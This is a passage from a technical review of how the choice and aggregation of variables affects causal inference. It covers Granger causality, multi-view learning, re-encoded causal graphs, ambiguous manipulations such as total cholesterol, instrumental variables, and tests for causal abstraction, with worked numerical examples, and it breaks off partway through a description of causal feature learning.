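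Their method uses Granger causality, a measure based on prediction. One series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future better than the other's own past does. This isn't the same as an effect under intervention, since a hidden common cause can also make one series useful for predicting another. For groups of variables, the measure is

F = ln(|Σ| / |Σ′|)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors from predictions made without the driver's past, and Σ′ is the covariance matrix of the errors from predictions that use it. The vertical bars stand for the determinant, which reflects the volume over which the errors spread.

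Suppose voxel P fluctuates at random. One time step later, voxel Q moves with P and voxel R moves against it. Q and R each have independent noise as strong as P's signal. These are the results for different regions:

| Regions | Influence between regions (F) |
|---|---|
| P, and the average of Q and R | 0 |
| P, and the pair Q and R | 1.10, from P |
| The pair P and Q, and R | 0.69, from the pair |
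| All three in one region | nothing to measure |

Averaging Q and R cancels P's influence completely. Analyzed as a pair, they give F = ln 3, or about 1.10. If the data are Gaussian, F is twice the amount, in nats, by which the driver's past reduces uncertainty about the target, so P's past provides about 0.55 nats, or 0.79 bits. If R had moved with P instead of against it, the average would also have given 1.10. Averaging is therefore harmless when voxels respond alike with equal noise, but an analyst who has only the averages can't check whether they do.

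Barrett and colleagues show that F, like mutual information, doesn't change when the variables within a region are re-encoded in any reversible linear way, such as replacing Q and R with their sum and difference. But F depends on which voxels are in which region. In the third row, for example, the driver seems to be a region containing both P and Q, although Q has no effect on R.

If a researcher keeps every voxel, a linear model that predicts a 200-voxel region from its own previous state needs 40,000 coefficients for each time lag. A typical scan has far too few time points to estimate that many reliably, so the researcher may have to use averages or smaller regions anyway.

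### Views of one scene

Multi-view learning looks for what several groups of signals have in common, whereas Granger causality measures how much one group improves predictions about another. Each group is called a view, and might be a photograph, a caption or a medical test. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) allow each view to depend on only some of the latent variables. For example, an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection.

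Their main example has six latents and four views:

- View 1 depends on latents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- View 2 depends on latents 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.
- View 3 depends on latents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.
- View 4 depends on latents 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6.

The latents that a set of views has in common form a block. Views 1 and 2 share the block {1, 2, 3, 5}, for example, and all four views share {1, 2}. To learn a block, Yao and colleagues train one encoder network per view to minimize

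Σ E‖g(x) − g′(x′)‖ − Σ H(g(x))

The first sum runs over pairs of views and the second over single views. Here x and x′ are two views of the same case, g and g′ are their encoders, E is the average over cases, and H is entropy. The first term rewards encoders for producing the same output, so their outputs can't include anything that only one view contains. On its own, this term would allow every encoder to output a constant. The entropy term prevents this by rewarding outputs that spread evenly over the available range.

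Yao and colleagues prove that the best encoders recover the shared block up to a smooth re-encoding. The output for {1, 2} contains all the information about these two latents and nothing else, but it may mix them. The proof requires continuous latents, a known block size, and views that are smooth, invertible functions of their own latents. The latents may influence one another, so a block isn't always a natural latent. Each view determines the block, but the views can remain dependent once the block is known.

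Learned blocks can be divided into smaller ones. The overlap of two blocks can always be recovered, and so can the rest of a block if it is independent of the overlap. Latent 3 can therefore be isolated from {1, 2, 3} if it is independent of {1, 2}. But no combination of blocks separates latent 1 from latent 2, because they occur in exactly the same views.

So the assignment of sensors to views determines which blocks exist. We can see this by pooling some of the four views, without discarding any measurements:

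| Views available to the learner | Blocks shared by two or more views |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 11 different blocks, the smallest being {1, 2} |
| 1 and 2 pooled, 3, 4 | {1, 2, 4, 6}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5, 6} |
| 1 and 2 pooled, 3 and 4 pooled | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |

In the last row, each pooled view depends on all six latents. The learner can still recover all the information about the six, but the method doesn't separate one latent from another. Dividing the sensors more finely helps only up to a point, because each view must determine every latent it depends on, and a single pixel doesn't determine the shape of an object.

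In a simulation of the four-view example with independent latents, Yao and colleagues could predict the shared latents almost perfectly from the learned representation but could not predict the others at all. They chose independent latents because a latent that depended on the shared ones would be partly predictable from the representation even if the encoder had ignored it.

Yao and colleagues also tested how well their method separates individual latents in images, using pairs of images that differed in a random subset of factors, such as an object's position or colour. On a scale where 1 means that each learned variable reflects a single factor, the method scored 0.42 on one dataset and 0.30 on another, both far from full separation. An earlier method that learns by reconstructing the images scored 0.11 and 0.09. They suspect their method did better because it avoids reconstruction.

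In a third experiment, the views were two images and a caption. A single training run recovered both the block shared by the two images and the block shared by an image and its caption, matching earlier methods that handled only one pair at a time. For this comparison, the researchers told the learner which latents belonged to which block. In all these experiments, they knew which latents each view contained because they generated the views themselves, but someone who divides a real machine's sensors into views usually doesn't know this.

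### Averages over time

Time can be pooled too. Suppose that X fluctuates at random, and each value of Y is the previous value of X plus equally strong noise:

Y(t + 1) = X(t) + noise

When X and Y are recorded at every step, Y correlates with the previous value of X but not the current one, so the time order indicates the direction of the effect. Suppose instead that a recorder stores only averages over blocks of k steps. Of the k effects on Y in a block, k − 1 come from X values in the same block, and the first comes from the previous block. The correlation of average Y with average X is (k − 1)/(k√2) when both are from the same block and 1/(k√2) when average X is from the previous block.

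| Steps in each average | Correlation with X in the same block | Correlation with X in the previous block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

If each time step is one second, averaging over one-minute blocks makes a delayed effect of X on Y look almost entirely simultaneous. The correlation within a block is symmetric, so it would be just as strong if Y drove X. Only the weak correlation between neighbouring blocks still shows the direction, and detecting a correlation of 0.01 would take tens of thousands of blocks.

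This is a special case of a model in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf, 2018), in which X and Y can also depend on their own previous values. The paper shows that ignoring time altogether can be just as misleading. In the example above, current X and current Y are uncorrelated, yet permanently holding X at x would raise the average of Y by x.

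They also show how to choose averages that preserve the causal relationship. If we average Y over steps 1 to 10, we should average X over steps 0 to 9, so that every cause is matched with its effect. The average of Y then equals the average of X plus noise, whether we observe X or set it ourselves. If Y keeps a fraction γ of its value from one step to the next, the matching average of X must include earlier steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ for each step back. An analyst therefore needs to know the delay and γ to choose the right average, and both are hard to estimate from data already averaged over long blocks.

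### Finding groups in the data

Some methods infer the groups from the measurements. In 1997, Pierce and Kuipers studied a robot that starts without knowing what its sensors measure and groups them by how closely their readings are related. In the four-sensor example from the first section, this would put A with B and C with D, because the sensors in each pair always agree. Whether that grouping is good depends on what the learner will do with it. It is useful for finding duplicate sensors and averaging out their noise, but it is the worst split for a learner that looks for what the groups have in common. Grouping by correlation would never produce a better split for that learner, such as {A,C} and {B,D}.

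Granger causality could also guide a search for groups, and Barrett and colleagues discuss finding large-scale variables through causal independence. But simply searching for regions that influence one another as little as possible would not work. In the three-voxel example, the search could put all the voxels in one region, or average Q and R and so make P appear to have no effect. Someone would still have to set the number of regions and specify how the search may summarize each one. The search would also take the voxels and the time step as given.

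The method of Yao and colleagues infers part of the grouping during training. In its more general form, each view has one encoder, and learned switches select which of the encoder's outputs belong to each shared block. Among solutions that fit equally well, training favors those with the most shared outputs, so nobody has to specify the block sizes in advance. This optimization is difficult in practice, and Yao and colleagues suggest tuning the block sizes instead. The switches group only the learned latents, so the user must still divide the sensors into views and specify the number of latents behind each view.

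Trying every way of grouping the sensors is rarely feasible. There are 15 ways to divide four sensors into groups and 115,975 ways to divide ten, and each would need its own training run.

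## How redefining variables changes a causal graph

The choice of variables can change both the correlations in the data and an analyst's conclusions about causes. Researchers often present these conclusions as a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If rain makes a road wet and the wet road makes cars skid, the graph is rain → wet road → skidding.

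### From independence to arrows

Two assumptions connect these graphs to data. The first is the causal Markov assumption, which applies when no common cause is missing from the graph. Under this assumption, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, once we know its direct causes. If rain makes cars skid only by wetting the road, then once we know whether the road is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict skidding. The assumption also implies that two variables are independent if neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

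The causal faithfulness assumption holds that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. This rules out effects that cancel exactly. Suppose each unit of A adds 2 to B, each unit of B adds 1 to C, and each unit of A also directly subtracts 2 from C. The two effects of A on C cancel, so A and C can be independent even though the graph has an arrow between them. In several common types of model, only a vanishingly small share of the possible coefficients cancel in this way.

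With both assumptions, a search program can infer a graph from independencies, or a set of graphs that fit equally well, but it takes the variables as given.

### Two positions, described twice

Spirtes considers pairs of particles with positions P₁ and P₂ along a line. Across many pairs, the positions are independent, each with variance 1, and a particle stays where it is unless something moves it. The graph has no arrow between P₁ and P₂. Now we re-encode the positions:

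C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

We can recover the positions from C and D, since P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. C and D each have variance 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

Yet neither variable affects the other, since an intervention on C alone does not change D, and vice versa. Spirtes argues that they have no hidden common cause either. The positions don't count as one, because they describe the same state at the same moment as C and D, and in his models causes always come before their effects. C and D are therefore correlated without any causal connection, which violates the Markov assumption.

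The re-encoding also changes what it means to intervene on one variable:

| | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Set C to 0 and leave D alone | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Set P₁ to 0 and leave P₂ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Setting C alone moves both particles, and moving one particle changes both C and D.

Most people would say the positions are the real variables here, if only because each belongs to a separate place. Cholesterol is a less clear case. One drug might lower LDL alone, while another lowers total cholesterol and leaves the difference between LDL and HDL unchanged. The second drug changes one variable if the variables are the total and the difference, but two if they are LDL and HDL.

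Spirtes restores the Markov assumption by joining C and D with a double-headed arrow, which normally stands for a hidden common cause. He proves that a re-encoded system then satisfies the assumption if the original did, at least when effects are linear and the variables are Gaussian (follow a bell curve). But the arrow may now mean only that someone mixed two unrelated variables. In linear Gaussian systems, any correlation could have arisen this way, so a correlation alone is no longer evidence of a causal connection, even an indirect one.

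### A chain that becomes a loop

Re-encoding can also add arrows. In another of Spirtes's examples, A affects B and B doesn't affect A. At each time step, A takes the value e₁, and B takes three times the previous value of A plus e₂. The background terms e₁ and e₂ are independent and stay constant over time. If we again define C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, the equations become:

C(t + 1) = 2C(t) − D(t) + (2e₁ + e₂)

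D(t + 1) = 4C(t) − 2D(t) + (e₁ + 2e₂)

Each new variable now depends on the previous values of both, and their background terms are correlated. The system settles after two steps, and we can then rewrite the equations as:

C = D − (2e₁ + e₂)

D = (4C + e₁ + 2e₂)/3

The graph now has arrows from C to D and from D to C, so A → B has become a loop. For example, if e₁ is 1 and e₂ is 0, then A is 1 and B is 3, so C is 5 and D is 7.

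Intervening on one variable in the loop can keep the other from settling. If we hold A at 2, B settles at 6. But if we hold C at 6 and let D follow its own equation, D goes from 7 to 11, 3, 19 and −13, and the swings keep doubling. Holding C fixed requires changing both A and B at every step, and these changes feed back into D.

A search program that would work well on A and B can fail on C and D. Other programs can handle either correlated background terms or loops, but they are slower and give less specific answers. Re-encoding tends to produce graphs with both, and when Spirtes wrote in 2007, no known program was provably reliable for such graphs.

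Re-encoding can break the faithfulness assumption too. If two other variables are independent given A and B, they are also independent given C and D, which contain the same information. But the graph drawn with C and D may have extra arrows, so it may not imply this independence.

### Can interventions or simplicity select the variables?

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a background term. Suppose a matrix W contains the direct effects among the variables x, and M is an invertible matrix that re-encodes them as y = Mx. The two descriptions are:

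x(t + 1) = Wx(t) + e

y(t + 1) = MWM⁻¹y(t) + Me

The matrices W and MWM⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, so if the system settles in one description, it also settles in the other. Eberhardt's analysis covers models in which the background terms stay constant while the system settles. He doesn't know whether the same results hold when those terms change at every step.

His title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. We need a date to define grue in terms of green and blue, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define green. The definitions alone don't make either pair of words more basic, and they don't make the positions more basic than C and D, or the reverse.

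Eberhardt asks whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help select the variables. Being able to intervene isn't enough in Spirtes's first example, because anyone who can set both particles can also set C alone. Some of these actions may be easier than others, but that depends on the equipment as well as the particles. Some interventions, like holding C at 6, also prevent the system from settling. Eberhardt assumes for the sake of argument that this doesn't happen, because a method that can't identify the variables even then wouldn't work in harder cases.

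A → B is simpler than the loop, but simplicity can't settle which of several equally simple descriptions to use. If the positions are Gaussian, (P₁ + P₂)/√2 and (P₁ − P₂)/√2 are also independent, with variance 1, and there are infinitely many other such pairs. Preferring the simpler graph can also be a mistake. Once the second system has settled, A and B − 3A are independent, so a search program would find no arrow between them. Their graph is simpler than A → B, but an analyst who preferred it would miss that changing A changes B.

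Data that don't follow a bell curve can rule out some of these alternatives. If each position is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the sum and the difference are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because the difference must be 0 whenever the sum is 2 or −2. Independent component analysis uses this kind of evidence to find the independent sources behind a set of measurements. But in the second system those sources are e₁ and e₂, so the method would find A and B − 3A instead of A and B.

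### Two diets with the same total

Re-encoding at least preserves the information needed to work out what an intervention does to the original variables. A sum or average doesn't. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a simplified example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Suppose that each point of LDL above 130 adds 0.2 percentage points to a patient's risk, and that each point of HDL above 70 subtracts 0.2. With these invented numbers, two diets can lower total cholesterol equally but have opposite effects:

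| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 130 | 70 | 200 | 10% |
| Diet 1 | 110 | 70 | 180 | 6% |
| Diet 2 | 130 | 50 | 180 | 14% |

Lowering the total to 180 is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, meaning that the value of the total doesn't determine the values of the variables that affect risk. Even with perfect randomization, a trial of diet 1 would find that lowering total cholesterol reduces risk, a trial of diet 2 would find that it raises risk, and neither trial would show why.

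In Spirtes and Scheines's example, LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if only HDL is high and 0.8 if only LDL is high. Their figures imply a rate of 0.48 in the whole population and 0.61 among people whose total is naturally medium. Setting the total to medium could therefore lower the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on whether HDL or LDL is the high one, and neither result matches the observed rate of 0.61.

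If both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol gave a heart disease risk of 0.3, the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease would be determinate. Formal tests of whether a macro-variable is valid build on this condition. But total cholesterol would meet the condition only for heart disease, and its effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone would still be ambiguous. The faithfulness assumption rules out equal risks as a coincidence, so Spirtes and Scheines modify it to allow for summary variables that meet the condition.

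The problem also arises with variables that aren't sums. Suppose an analyst records only whether two coins show the same side. Spirtes points out that turning over either coin is an equally natural way to change "same" to "different". If the first coin controls a lamp and the second doesn't, only turning over the first affects the lamp.

### False arrows and missing shocks

Total cholesterol can also mislead a search program that uses only observational data. Suppose HDL causes disease 1, LDL causes disease 2, and the data contain only the two diseases and total cholesterol. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL are independent, so the diseases are too. But among people with medium total cholesterol, the probabilities in the example imply that 78% of those without disease 1 have disease 2, compared with 49% of those with disease 1. This is because someone with a medium total and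 no disease 1 probably has low HDL and therefore high LDL.

*Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that standard programs draw false causal arrows from this pattern. When two independent variables become dependent once a third is known, the programs treat them as causes of the third. They therefore draw disease 1 → total cholesterol ← disease 2, as if the diseases changed cholesterol levels. The same happens with disease 1 and dairy consumption, if dairy raises LDL but not HDL. The programs correctly draw an arrow from dairy to total cholesterol, but also a false one from disease 1.

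One response is to make the programs more cautious. Spirtes and Scheines list twelve possible effects among total cholesterol, heart disease and the two other diseases. A program that assumes unambiguous manipulations rules out six of them, while one that allows ambiguity rules out only two and returns "can't tell" for the rest. The caution is justified here. One of the four effects it no longer rules out is that of total cholesterol on disease 1, which does occur when a drug changes the total through HDL.

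As a remedy, Casini and colleagues try to detect the faulty variable. They assume that every ordinary variable has a shock of its own, a source of variation that doesn't come from the other variables in the model. Total cholesterol has no such shock because HDL and LDL determine it completely. The shock to HDL affects the total and disease 1, and the shock to LDL affects the total and disease 2. If the diseases influenced total cholesterol, the total would also have a shock that affected neither disease.

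Independent component analysis can, under some conditions, find which shocks affect which variables. Casini and colleagues prove that a variable Y must be ambiguous in this sense, with exactly two components, if:

- X and Z are independent of each other but both depend on Y
- X and Z become dependent once we know Y
- Y has no shock of its own

The method for finding the shocks needs non-Gaussian data and observed variables that include an effect of each component. If an analyst observes only dairy, total cholesterol and disease 1, total cholesterol has a shock that disease 1 doesn't share, and the relation between the two remains uncertain. The analyst would need to observe more variables to resolve it.

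Measurement error would be a problem too. A noisy blood test gives measured total cholesterol a shock of its own, which makes it look like an ordinary variable. The main example also has four shocks behind its three observed variables, but the basic form of independent component analysis finds at most as many sources as there are measurements. Casini and colleagues leave recovering the shocks to other methods and don't test their proposal on data.

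### When the available actions set the direction

Averaging variables can make even the direction of causation ambiguous. In the four-variable model from the first section, either average can look like the cause of the other, depending on which of the detailed variables someone can change. *Phenomenological Causality* proposes accepting this ambiguity and defining causal direction relative to a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation.

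The paper applies this definition to an urn of red and blue balls. Players can replace a red ball with a blue one, replace a blue ball with a red one, add a red ball, or remove a red ball. The two replacements change the number of blue balls but preserve the total, so the number of red balls still equals a constant minus the number of blue ones. Adding or removing a red ball changes that constant but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls. If players could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would reverse, even though the replacements would be the same.

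Starting from a list of elementary actions avoids a circular definition, in which we need to know the causes to decide what counts as an intervention and need interventions to define the causes. However, we then have to decide which actions belong on the list. This may be obvious for a machine with one knob for each variable, but for gross national product, people would probably disagree about the list as much as about the causes.

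Some variables can't be changed one at a time. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so changing one means changing at least one other. The effect of an extra hour of exercise on health therefore depends on whether the hour comes from work or from sleep.

### Confounding in a shop

Two variables are confounded when their relationship in the data differs from the effect of intervening on one of them, usually because they share a common cause. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that this mismatch can also arise without a common cause when the variables are totals of other variables.

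Their example is a shop with two products whose sales vary independently. The owner wants to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the first product costs $10 and sells 100 units a day on average, the second costs $2 and sells 300, and both sales figures have the same variance. In past data, each extra unit of total sales then goes with $6 of extra revenue on average, because half of the variation in the total comes from each product. The owner can raise total sales from 400 to 440 in several ways:

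| Way of selling 40 more units | Extra units of each product | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the pattern in past data | 20 and 20 | $240 |
| Advertise only the second product | 0 and 40 | $80 |
| Expand to similar customers elsewhere | 10 and 30 | $160 |

Suppose two owners have the same past data. The one who used the first method would find exactly the effect those data suggest, and would conclude that nothing confounds total sales and revenue. The one who used the second would find a third of that effect, and would conclude that something confounds them.

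Zhu and colleagues justify the word "confounding" by re-encoding the sales figures. With the second method, the variables are total sales and sales of the first product, and the owner changes one without changing the other. In past data, sales of the first product correlate with total sales and also affect revenue, so they act as a confounder.

Real confounding can also seem to disappear. Suppose hot weather raises sales of the first product and also brings in other income, so that past data show $8 of extra income per unit instead of $6. The weather is then an ordinary confounder. But if the owner promotes both products and three quarters of the extra units come from the first, each extra unit brings in an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = $8, which matches the past data.

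Zhu and colleagues recommend setting a total by drawing the detailed variables at random from their usual distribution given that total, which they call a natural macro-intervention. They prove that if the detailed variables are unconfounded, the totals are also unconfounded under this intervention. Using it doesn't require knowing the detailed causal mechanism. But what counts as natural depends on the population. In a town where sales of the first product vary more, the same change in the total would naturally include more of that product and bring in more revenue.

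In a gas at equilibrium, the natural intervention comes about by itself. According to Zhu and colleagues, the molecules have the same distribution of states whether someone sets the volume or pressure or only observes it. A shop has no comparable process to restore its usual mix of products.

### Instrumental variables

When researchers can't run an experiment, they often use an instrumental variable, something that affects a treatment but can affect the outcome only through that treatment. To estimate the effect of education on wages, for example, Angrist and Krueger (1991) used people's quarter of birth, which slightly changes how long they stay in school. Even if a hidden factor influences both schooling and wages, dividing the instrument's effect on wages by its effect on schooling gives the effect of schooling on wages.

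The treatment is often a total, such as years of education, calories eaten or gross domestic product. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, examine what the method estimates when the parts of the total have different effects. For linear models, the estimate and the effect of a policy are:

estimate = Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ

effect of policy = Σ βⱼdⱼ

Here βⱼ is the effect of part j on the outcome, αⱼ is the weight of part j in the total, δⱼ is the instrument's effect on part j, and dⱼ is how much the policy changes part j for each unit added to the total.

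Suppose a year of kindergarten raises later wages by 2% and a year of high school raises them by 8%. If an instrument changes only the time spent in high school, the estimated effect of a year of education is 8%. That estimate is correct for high school, but a government that relied on it to add a year of kindergarten would raise later wages by only 2%.

Tsao and colleagues identify two main conditions under which the estimate is right. The first is that every part has the same effect relative to its weight in the total, so it doesn't matter how the policy changes the parts. This would mean that an extra year of kindergarten is worth as much as an extra year of high school. The second is that the policy changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument does. This would require either a coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument works, which researchers who observe only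 the total don't have. The estimate can also be right if the errors happen to cancel.

In one simulation, the instrument raised both parts of the total equally, while the intervention raised the first part by 2 and lowered the second by 1 for each unit added to the total. The second part had an effect of 2 on the outcome. If the first part has an effect of 0, the formulas give an estimate of 1 and a true effect of −2, so the estimate has the wrong sign. Larger samples bring the estimate closer to 1, not to −2.

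Tsao and colleagues conclude that the error has no upper limit, but this depends partly on interventions that raise some parts while lowering others. If the parts simply add up, and neither the instrument nor the policy lowers any of them, both formulas are weighted averages of the same effects, so the error can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest effects. In the education example, the estimate could be wrong by at most 6 percentage points, which is still enough to make a poor policy look good.

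Researchers can't detect the problem from the usual data. Tsao and colleagues prove that if all the background terms are Gaussian, a model in which the treatment is a single variable and the instrument also affects the outcome directly would produce identical data. Comparing several instruments helps a little. If their estimates differ, something is wrong, though economists often attribute such differences to instruments that influence different groups of people. If the estimates agree, the instruments may simply change the treatment's parts in the same proportions. In simulations with 1,000 cases each, a standard test for such differences worked well with two strong instruments, but at a strict significance level it rarely found the problem if either instrument was weak.

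Targeting Zhu and colleagues' natural intervention doesn't solve the problem either. Tsao and colleagues point out that selecting cases where the total happens to have a certain value keeps the influence of any hidden common cause, which the instrument was meant to remove. They recommend that researchers defend their choice of total as explicitly as they defend their instrument. The problem arises only when the total is the treatment, not when it is the instrument or the outcome.

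## How macro-variables are tested and chosen

Total cholesterol is a poor causal variable, but other summaries work much better. In a sealed container, for example, the temperature of a gas determines its pressure, whatever the individual molecules are doing. Researchers have proposed formal tests for telling good summaries from bad ones, and algorithms that search for good ones in data.

### Exact transformations

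Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare two ways of predicting what an intervention does to the macro-variables. We can intervene on the micro-variables, let the detailed model run and summarise the result. Or we can translate the intervention into one on the macro-variables and let the macro-model run. The macro-model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if both ways give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention:

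P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

Here X stands for the micro-variables and Y for the macro-variables. The rule τ computes a macro-state from a micro-state, i is an intervention on the micro-variables, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the macro-variables.

Suppose two taps fill three tanks. The first tap sends 60% of its water to tank 1 and 20% to each of the others. The second sends half to tank 2 and half to tank 3. If the taps run at 30 and 0 litres a minute, the tanks receive 18, 6 and 6 litres a minute, an average of 10. If they run at 0 and 30, the tanks receive 0, 15 and 15, also an average of 10. The average flow from the taps therefore determines the average flow into the tanks, even though the amount each tank receives differs between the two cases.

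For linear models, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages work in this way if the effects of each cause add up to the same total, a. With n causes W and m effects Z, the macro-model is:

average of Z = (an/m) × average of W + noise

In the example, a is 1, n is 2 and m is 3, so the average flow into the tanks is two thirds of the average flow from the taps. (The original paper leaves n out of the coefficient. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) corrects it.) If the second tap leaked half its water, running it at 30 would give the tanks an average of only 5 litres. The same average flow from the taps could then have two different effects, so the transformation would no longer be exact.

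The result also depends on which interventions we allow. The proof covers setting all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. If we set only the first tap while the second keeps fluctuating, the average fluctuates too. We haven't set the average to any value, so no macro-intervention matches what we did. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their other examples would also stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

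The matching of interventions must also preserve their order. If one micro-intervention only adds to another, the same must be true of their macro-level counterparts. Suppose X₂ always equals −X₁ and the macro-variable is their sum. If nobody intervenes, the sum is always 0, as if someone were holding it there. If someone sets X₂ to 0, the sum varies with X₁, as if nobody were intervening. Without the order rule, a macro-model could describe an undisturbed system as one that someone is controlling.

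Causal loops can be legitimate under this definition. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a linear process that unfolds over time has an exact summary in terms of the values it settles at, and that this summary can contain loops even though the process has none. This requires the background terms to stay constant and each step to bring any two different states closer together, so that the process settles whichever variables we hold fixed. The loop between C and D in the previous section doesn't meet this condition, because D never settles when we hold C at 6.

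A system can have many exact transformations, and Rubenstein and colleagues give no rule for choosing among them.

### One cluster for each macro-variable

Beckers and Halpern show that an exact transformation can connect unrelated models. Suppose a model of the weather and a model of a bank each have fixed starting conditions that allow only one outcome, and neither model allows interventions. If τ maps every state of the weather to the bank's one outcome, the bank model is an exact transformation of the weather model. A map in the other direction likewise makes the weather model an exact transformation of the bank model.

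Requiring the match to hold for all starting conditions removes this example but not all others. In one model, X₂ copies X₁, and we may set only X₁. In a second model, X₁ and X₂ are unrelated, and we may only set both to the same value. Each model passes as a transformation of the other if we match "set X₁" in the first with "set both" in the second. This happens because we chose τ and ω separately, so Beckers and Halpern let τ determine ω. A micro-intervention counts only if τ maps the micro-states it leaves possible to exactly the macro-states that some macro-intervention leaves possible.

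Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires that every intervention on the macro-variables be achievable through the micro-variables. The micro-variables must also divide into clusters that don't overlap, one for each macro-variable and possibly one more for the micro-variables that the macro-model leaves out.

Suppose 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and the members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The macro-model contains the advertisements, the number of votes in favour from each group, and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group matches a macro-intervention because it fixes the group's total. Fixing only one person's vote does not, because the total still varies with the other 32 votes.

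Overlapping clusters cause problems even when no variable in the system affects another. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels with two macro-variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are black, because the halves share a quarter of the grid. We can set both counts together to any compatible pair of values, but we can't set one and leave the other free.

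The ban on overlap also rules out some of the re-encodings in the previous section. Spirtes's C and D don't form a constructive abstraction of the particle positions P₁ and P₂, because each uses both positions. But if an analyst starts with C and D as the micro-variables, P₁ and P₂ are ruled out for the same reason. The definition therefore can't be used to tell whether the starting variables were themselves mixtures of other variables.

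### Measures of abstraction quality

Few summaries of real systems are exact, so researchers also need to measure how inexact a summary is. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty such measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a small transformer and a 1970s processor. For each system, they hand-built a macro-model known to be right and a map from micro-variables to macro-variables. They also made broken versions to see which measures would detect the faults.

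The causal abstraction error closely follows the definition of an exact transformation. It is the average difference, over many random interventions, between the macro-model's prediction and the summarised output of the detailed model. Some of these interventions also disturb micro-variables that the map leaves out. If disturbing them changes the summary, the map has left out something that matters.

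The causal abstraction error detected the fault in all six of the study's controlled tests, but it missed two when the left-out variables were not disturbed. No measure based on observed outputs, sensitivity to inputs or shared information was reliable across the tests. This is partly by design, since the broken versions either looked the same as the correct ones when nobody intervened or failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, copies part of the network's state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the macro-model predicts. More surprisingly, it detected only two of the six faults, partly because it checks only the output and not the steps in between.

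In most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect a fault, but rare errors took more. Méloux and colleagues tested a transformer that ranks the numbers in a list against a macro-model that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. This happens less often in longer lists, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length. In one of the six tests, disturbing the left-out variables made the fault harder to detect because it raised the error of the correct version too.

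These results show how well a measure can judge a map that someone has already chosen. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't stop anyone from making a map complicated enough to pass, which is a serious problem if the map between a network and an algorithm can be any function. All their macro-models were also deterministic.

### Causal feature learning

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* and its successor, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, describe causal feature learning, which builds macro-variables from data instead of testing ones that someone has proposed. The later method starts with a set of detailed causes i, such as images, and a set of detailed effects j, such as recordings of brain activity. An experimenter can manipulate the cause to any state i, for example by showing a particular image. The method sorts both sets into classes:

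- Two causes i₁ and i₂ are in the same class if P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every effect j.
- Two effects j₁ and j₂ are in the same class if P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every cause i.

The notation man(i) means that the experimenter has set the cause to i. Each class of causes is one value of the macro-cause, and each class of effects is one value of the macro-effect. Images in the same class have the same effects, so manipulating the macro-cause can't be ambiguous.

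The paper illustrates the method with 100 simulated neurons that respond to images. An image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes half the neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a regular rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons ignore the image, and half the time they produce a rhythm of their own. The procedure has five steps:

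1. Show 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, and record the response to each.
2. Estimate how probable every recording would be after every image. This gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each recording.
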